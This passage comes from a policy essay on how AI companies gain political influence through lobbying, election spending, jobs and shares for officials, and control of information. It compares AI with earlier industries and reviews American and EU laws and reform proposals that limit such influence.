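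AI's election spending is already closer to that of older industries than its lobbying spending is. The $79 million spent on congressional elections in 2026 is nearly twice what the drug industry gave in an average federal election cycle, even though the drug industry spends much more on lobbying. AI investors and executives seem to have followed crypto's example of spending heavily on elections before building a large lobbying operation.

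### Is AI an exception?

People who expect AI companies to have more influence than earlier industries give several reasons. Each reason describes a real feature of AI, but most also apply to at least one older industry.

Crypto is a recent example of an industry that gained political power as quickly as AI has. Its companies used their enormous market valuations to become the largest political contributors of 2024. Callander, who worries that AI companies will soon be too powerful to regulate, cites crypto as a warning.

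In 1846, at the height of Britain's railway boom, Parliament passed more than 250 railway acts, and many members owned railway shares. The rules barred them from voting on lines in which they had a direct interest, but they could trade votes with colleagues who had interests in other lines. Rui Esteves and Gabriel Geisler Mesevage estimated in *Private Benefits, Public Vices* (2021) that such trades accounted for nearly a quarter of the railway bills that Parliament approved.

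American railroads also became powerful before anyone regulated them properly. Congress created a federal railway commission in 1887 and gave it real power over prices in 1906, when the railroads were among the largest companies in the country. Governments can therefore regulate an industry that has already become powerful, but it may take them decades, which could be too slow if dangerous AI arrives within a few years.

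Investors value frontier developers mainly for products that don't exist yet, so a company can promise officials enormous benefits that nobody can check. The American nuclear power industry did this in the 1950s, when it had almost nothing to sell. In 1957 a government study estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Manufacturers and power companies said they wouldn't build reactors if they had to bear that risk. Congress limited their total liability for an accident to $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million.

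Nuclear companies won a limit on their liability before the first large commercial plant had opened. It was much the same protection as OpenAI supported in Illinois in 2026. It did not stop regulators from imposing costly new safety rules after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, by which time few power companies were ordering new reactors. The limit still exists in an amended form.

**The state as customer.** A government that depends on a company's models for defense may hesitate to restrict them. The obvious comparison is Boeing, a major military supplier and one of America's largest exporters. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to say the plane was safe. Trump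 announced the next day that it would be grounded, and it stayed grounded for 20 months.

Despite Boeing's importance to the state, regulators restricted it once the danger was obvious and other countries had already acted. Boeing had more influence before the crashes, when regulators relied on its technical knowledge, as they often have to do with AI developers.

A large customer also has power over its suppliers. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, the government told agencies to stop buying them. A developer with large military contracts may gain protection from some restrictions but lose the freedom to refuse the government's demands.

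AI companies often argue that strict rules would let China take the lead. American aircraft makers and their supporters made a similar argument in the 1960s, when Britain and France were building Concorde, a supersonic airliner, and the Soviet Union had its own. They warned that the United States would lose the market unless the government paid for an American version. President Nixon agreed, but Congress ended the funding in 1971 after campaigns over the plane's cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. Both foreign planes were commercial failures.

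Ending a subsidy is easier than banning a product that companies already sell, so the case doesn't prove that Congress would reject the same argument about AI. Military competition is also more frightening than competition over passenger planes. But rivalry with China can support restrictions too, and it is the main reason for the American limits on chip exports.

The most unusual feature of the AI industry is that the heads of several companies say publicly that their products could cause a disaster. Tobacco and oil executives spent decades denying or playing down the harm from theirs.

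The closest precedent may be DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. DuPont at first disputed the evidence that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. In 1986 it began to support international limits, which governments agreed to the next year in the Montreal Protocol, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. By then scientists had stronger evidence. DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes, and an international treaty would bind its competitors.

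AI executives have gone further in one respect by warning about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Their warnings make the tobacco industry's strategy harder to use. A legislator who wants strict rules for frontier models can quote the industry's own leaders, which no legislator could do about cigarettes in 1965.

The comparison also suggests a limit to that support. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell its customers something else, but a company that depends on frontier AI has no safe substitute that would earn as much, so it has more reason to fight a ban on its main product.

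## Laws and institutions that limit this influence

American laws on bribery, conflicts of interest and campaign money apply to AI companies as they do to any other business. They are strictest about a secret deal with one official, and much weaker when an official favors a company in the hope of a job that nobody has promised. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to disclose more of what they know.

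### Bribes and later rewards

The federal bribery statute makes it a crime to give, offer or promise a federal official anything of value, including jobs and shares, to influence an official act. The penalty is up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to three times the value of the bribe, according to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

Prosecutors have to prove an exchange, which the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2044* compares to a contract. They can do this by showing a pattern of payments and official acts. A reputation for rewarding lenient officials would help a company get officials to trust its promises, but it could also become evidence against the company.

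The statute also makes it a lesser offence to reward a federal official "for or because of" an official act, even afterwards and without any bargain. The legal survey *Public Corruption* notes that this offence, unlike bribery, also covers former officials. A developer could therefore commit a crime by hiring a former Commerce Department official as thanks for lifting an order. But since a 1999 Supreme Court ruling, prosecutors have had to link the reward to a particular official act, and a developer that hires an able person for real work can say that it hired them for that work.

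A different federal law covers state and local officials. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2024, ruling 6 to 3 in *Snyder v. United States* that it forbids bribes but not rewards for past acts. James Snyder, the mayor of Portage, Indiana, had accepted $13,000 from a truck dealership that had won city contracts, according to Dykema's *Decision Alert*. He said the money was a consulting fee.

A payment made after an official acts is still a bribe if the two sides agreed on it before the official acted, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *SCOTUS continues to curtail prosecutors* explains. But if there was no earlier agreement, a California legislator who weakens an AI bill and later gets a consulting contract from a developer doesn't break the federal law at issue in *Snyder*. California could still prosecute under its own laws, and Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Leaves It to States to Prosecute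 Corrupt Gratuities* (2024) describes the ruling as leaving such cases to the states.

*Snyder* is the latest in a line of decisions that have gradually narrowed anti-corruption law since at least 2010, according to *US Supreme Court Holds That Federal Bribery Law Does Not Criminalize Gratuities* (Good, Junck and colleagues, 2024). In 2016 the Supreme Court held that arranging a meeting is not in itself an official act, so a gift that buys only access may not be a bribe. The justices worried that broad laws would turn ordinary courtesies into crimes. In *Snyder* they gave gift cards, lunches and framed photos as examples, according to *Supreme Court Holds That Federal Bribery Law Applies Only To Quid Pro* (Gibson Dunn, 2024).

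The bribery statute covers the president too, but a prosecution would be very hard because the Court gave presidents broad immunity for official acts in another 2024 decision. Prosecutors may show what a president received, but they can't use his private records or his advisers' testimony to examine the official act itself.

### Conflicts of interest and waivers

A separate criminal law bars executive branch officials from taking part in a particular matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or a company with which they are negotiating a job. It applies even when nobody has offered the official anything. An order against one developer is a particular matter, and so is a rule for a handful of developers, but broad economic policy is not.

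This law covers shares and job negotiations, but not the hope of a job. An official who expects a developer to offer her a job after she leaves office has nothing to declare. The law also exempts small holdings, including up to $15,000 of shares in a listed company whose case the official is deciding. This exemption does little harm, since an 8% rise in the share price would add only $1,200 to a $15,000 holding. The exemption doesn't cover shares in an unlisted company such as OpenAI.

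Waivers are a bigger weakness. The person who appointed an official can grant one after deciding that the official's financial interest is too small to affect the work, and that person usually wants the official to do the job. David Sacks worked on AI policy under such waivers. Abolishing waivers would force more experts to sell their investments or stay out of government. Selling is easier than it sounds because officials can get a certificate that defers the tax on their gains, as Emil Michael did for his xAI stake.

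The conflict-of-interest law doesn't bind the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges. One reason to exempt the president is that some decisions belong to him alone, and nobody could make them if he had to withdraw. Other recent presidents voluntarily sold their individual shares, bought diversified funds or used a blind trust, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren. The letter cites an estimate that President Trump reported more than 14,000 trades in 2025, worth up to $1.06 billion. The law required him to disclose those trades but not to avoid them.

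### Share trading in Congress

The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that insider trading is illegal for members of Congress and required them to report their trades. ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026) explains that they must report a trade within 30 days of learning of it, and at most 45 days after it was made. AI policy can change faster than that. A member who bought shares in one of Anthropic's competitors on June 12, 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, could have sold them when the models returned 19 days later and reported both trades afterwards.

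In July 2026, the House voted 232 to 198 to pass the Stop Insider Trading Act, which would tighten the rules on stock trading by members of Congress, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026). In September it got 53 votes in the Senate, seven short of the number needed to advance. Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reported that Republicans had added a requirement for voters to show photo identification, which Democrats called a poison pill.

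The bill would have stopped members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying individual shares, but let them keep those they already owned. A member who held shares in an AI developer would still have gained from any decision that raised the share price. A rival bill that would make members sell their shares never got a committee hearing (Griffiths, 2026, *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*).

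House Republicans brought the narrow bill back in early December, then dropped it when some of their members objected that it was too weak. On December 4 they published a version that also covers the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court, and planned a vote for the following week. Like the narrow bill, it restricts purchases but seems to let officials keep shares they already own. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker in January, has promised that House Democrats will pass a more comprehensive ban, which the president could veto. Members of Congress can still trade shares in the companies they regulate.

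### Jobs after office

Most American rules on jobs after government let former officials take a new job but restrict what they can do in it. Former officials may never lobby the government for a company on a specific case they personally handled. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, and former senators may not lobby Congress for two. A former Commerce Department official could still join an AI developer the day after leaving and advise its lobbyists without contacting officials directly.

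These rules limit the use of connections but do little to stop companies from rewarding officials with jobs. A temporary ban on taking such jobs would do more, but its effect would still be limited. In the earlier example, an official stood to gain $750,000, in today's money, by softening a rule to improve her chance of a job that would start in three years. If a two-year ban delayed the job until year five, the gain would fall to about $620,000, still more than her expected costs of $600,000. If she acted on an unspoken hope of the job, so that her costs were only $300,000, the ban would have to last almost ten years before her costs outweighed the gain.

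A ban also affects honest officials. An engineer who could earn an extra $500,000 a year at a developer would lose $1 million during a two-year ban, and might never join the government. Tabakovic and Wollmann, who studied the patent office, warned against broad restrictions for this reason.

Under a narrower rule in banking, senior federal examiners may not work for a bank they have examined until a year after they leave their agency. Congress could apply the same rule to officials who test or approve frontier models. They could still join a competitor of the developer whose models they had reviewed. But patent examiners also favored firms that merely might hire them, and a ban covering one developer wouldn't prevent officials from doing the same.

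Presidents have sometimes gone further by making their appointees sign an ethics pledge. President Biden's pledge lengthened the waiting period for lobbying, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Because a president can cancel these pledges so quickly, they are weak protection against officials doing favors that are rewarded years later.

### Lobbying reports and hidden donors

Federal lobbying reports name the agency a company lobbied, but not the official its lobbyist met, the side the company took or what anyone asked for. They also list only people who spend at least 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months. A company wouldn't have to list an engineer who worked 500 hours in that time and spent 90 of them preparing for and attending meetings with officials. This omission is serious for a frontier developer because its engineers may be its most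 persuasive lobbyists.

Companies must join the EU's transparency register before they can meet European commissioners or senior Commission staff, and those officials publish whom they met, when and on what subject. Members of the European Parliament also have to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Readers can therefore learn that a developer met a particular official in the week before a decision, which American reports rarely reveal. American reports are better on spending, since they come out every quarter and name individual bills.

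The EU's lobbying register mostly doesn't cover lobbying of national governments, which is a large gap because they share the power to make EU law. It would not have shown the meetings between Mistral and French ministers before France opposed binding rules for AI models in 2023. France and Germany keep their own registers, so a researcher has to combine several. More detailed records also take time to keep, which is a much greater burden for a charity with three employees than for Google.

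Campaign finance law restricts gifts to candidates much more tightly than almost any other political spending. Federal law has banned companies from giving money to federal candidates since 1907. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that companies may spend unlimited sums on their own election advertising, and the first super PACs appeared within months.

A super PAC has to name its donors, but one of them can be a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its own donors. Suppose an AI developer gives $10 million to a nonprofit for general purposes, and the nonprofit gives $4 million to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as the source. The nonprofit's public tax return, which may appear more than a year later, doesn't name the developer. If the developer told the nonprofit to pass the money on, both could be breaking the ban on giving in someone else's name, but an understanding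 between them is hard to prove.

Enforcement is weak as well. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes to open an investigation, and no party may hold more than three of its six seats, so it often deadlocks. In spring 2025 it fell below four members and could not open any investigations.

Congress could require nonprofits to name large donors, because the Supreme Court ruling that freed election spending also upheld disclosure requirements. Companies and activists object that disclosure exposes donors to harassment. AI developers also worry about retaliation by the government, which a federal court found in 2026 had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. A company may decide not to fund critics of its opponents if it has to do so publicly. Limiting the amount of spending would be much harder than requiring disclosure, since it would take a constitutional amendment or a reversal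 by the Supreme Court.

### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. They must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The 2023 theft of information from OpenAI's messaging system would not have qualified, because the hacker didn't take any weights and nobody was hurt. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline, but that doesn't help when the developer doesn't have to report the incident.

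SB 53 deals sensibly with redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. METR had to negotiate for a similar right at Anthropic. Under the law, the California attorney general would at least know that the full document exists.

The act also protects whistleblowers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. Developers can't use contracts to stop them, and large developers must have an anonymous internal channel for complaints. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks. A salesperson who came across a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and an economist who thought the company was suppressing research on unemployment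 might have no protection. New York relies on its general labor law, which covers a wider range of workers, including former employees and contractors.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, and to test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for refusing, or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For Anthropic, 3% of annual revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

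Anthropic's public statement about how much AI was speeding up its research was true but left out the company's uncertainty. If a company answered a formal request from the Commission in this way and left out facts the Commission had asked for, the answer might count as misleading and break EU law. But the Commission has to know what to ask, and it needs experts who can understand the reply, whom the companies are also trying to hire.

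Independent testing avoids some of these problems if the developer doesn't control the tester. The best evidence comes from pollution audits rather than AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

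The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. A smoke reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about a model's dangers. Still, the result suggests that a law requiring audits of frontier models should not let developers choose and pay the auditor. Random assignment has drawbacks, because only a few organizations can test these models well, and each extra organization with deep access could leak trade secrets.

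### A dedicated agency or licensed private regulators

Better information helps little if the official who receives it answers to politicians whom the companies can pressure. Callander wants Congress to have an independent agency regulate AI, preferably a new one. A company that wanted to change the agency's mandate would then need a new law, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. Callander asks how different finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s rather than after.

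The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president may dismiss that bureau's director at will, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ordered its staff to stop most of their work, although the law creating the bureau was still in force. An agency like this protects the public from pressure on Congress much better than from pressure on the president, and frontier developers already concentrate on the president and his advisers.

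Callander suggests that if Congress doesn't want to create a new agency, it should assign AI to an existing one early and clearly. Several American agencies have some power over AI, so companies and activists can take their case to whichever is friendliest. The choice of agency would also determine what kind of expert is in charge, and an agency full of lawyers will regulate differently from one full of engineers. Callander acknowledges that a company that captured a single agency would have no other regulator to worry about.

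Callander's more radical proposal is to limit the forms of market power that turn into political power. Regulators might keep the part of the industry with the most money separate from the part with many workers and a sympathetic public. SpaceX now combines AI with rockets, satellite internet and a social network, almost the opposite of what he recommends. But splitting such companies could make them less efficient, and their successors could still lobby together through a trade association or fund the same super PAC.

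Ball objects to the central agency itself. In his 2025 paper, published more than a year before he joined OpenAI, he argues that AI developers would be only one of the groups trying to influence the agency. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all have income to protect from AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to ask for rules that slow the technology down. He also doubts that Congress would pay for the necessary experts and equipment.

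He proposes licensed private regulators instead:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of them, which sets safety standards and audits the developer every year.
3. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model can't sue the developer, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
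4. If a private regulator neglects its duties, the commission can revoke its license, and all its clients lose their protection.

The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, but whether it would work depends on the risk of revocation. If a developer saves $50 million a year by choosing a lenient regulator, and losing legal protection would cost it $2 billion, the choice is still profitable unless the chance of revocation is above 2.5% a year. The commission might also hesitate to strip several of the country's largest AI companies of protection at once.

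Ball recognizes that the private regulators would need staff from the industry, many of whom would own shares in it. He suggests requiring them to sell those shares, barring recent industry employees from the boards, or limiting the proportion of such employees on the staff. These are the same remedies as for government officials, and they would make hiring harder here too.

The Gujarat experiment provides a stronger objection, because under Ball's proposal, developers would choose who audits them. His commission could assign auditors at random, but that would remove much of the competition between regulators that he values. Legal protection for developers would also mean fewer lawsuits against them, and so fewer chances to see their internal documents. Lawsuits brought out the tobacco industry's internal documents.

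### Separating the state's shares from its regulators

A public wealth fund that owned shares in AI companies would need safeguards to stop the state from weakening its rules to protect its investment, and to stop politicians from using the fund's shares to control what models may output. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes keeping the shares in a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. The fund would have limited voting rights or none. The companies would get no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety rules, no preference in government contracts and no promise of a bailout.

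This would prevent the Commerce Department from managing a stake in OpenAI while deciding whether to stop its next model. The financial interest would remain, because Congress and the president would still want the fund to do well, and they can change the rules that the regulator enforces. Without votes, the fund would also lack the control that Senator Sanders wants from public ownership.

Selling most of the shares would do more to limit this influence. In the earlier example, a rule cost a state that owned 5% of OpenAI about $8.5 billion. If a fund had already sold 90% of that stake and invested the money around the world, it would have lost about $850 million on its remaining OpenAI shares. Norway goes further and invests its oil fund entirely abroad. But the public would miss part of the gain if OpenAI became far more valuable, and the fund couldn't easily sell so many shares until the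 company was listed on a stock exchange.

The fund could also base each dividend on its average value over five years, much as Alaska limits what it withdraws from its oil fund. If the fund's value then fell by 20%, the next payment would fall by only about 4%. Voters would have less reason to punish a politician for a new safety rule that lowered the fund's value, at least in the first year.

### Where the gaps are

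The table covers mainly American safeguards because most frontier developers are American. The laws on private gain do not cover the most powerful officials, and no general safeguard applies when the government owns a stake in an AI company.

| Means of influence | Main safeguards | Gap that remains | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Quarterly federal reports; the EU register | US reports omit the officials met and the requests made; the EU register misses most national governments | More record-keeping, which burdens small groups most |
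| Election spending | Super PACs name their donors | Nonprofits can hide the original source, and spending has no limit | Donors may face retaliation; a limit would need a constitutional change |
| Jobs for officials | Bribery law; withdrawal from cases during job talks; limits on later lobbying | An official can act on the hope of a job | Fewer experts in government |
| Shares owned by officials | Conflict-of-interest law; disclosure of trades | The law exempts the president and Congress, and allows waivers | Forced sales, and possibly fewer candidates with business experience |
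| Shares for the state | Proposals for a separate, diversified fund | Elected officials still want the fund to grow | Smaller gains for the public and less control over the companies |
| Control of information | SB 53; the RAISE Act from January 2027; the EU's power to demand information and test models | Narrow definitions of incidents; officials may not know what to ask for | Expert staff, and a greater risk of leaked trade secrets |
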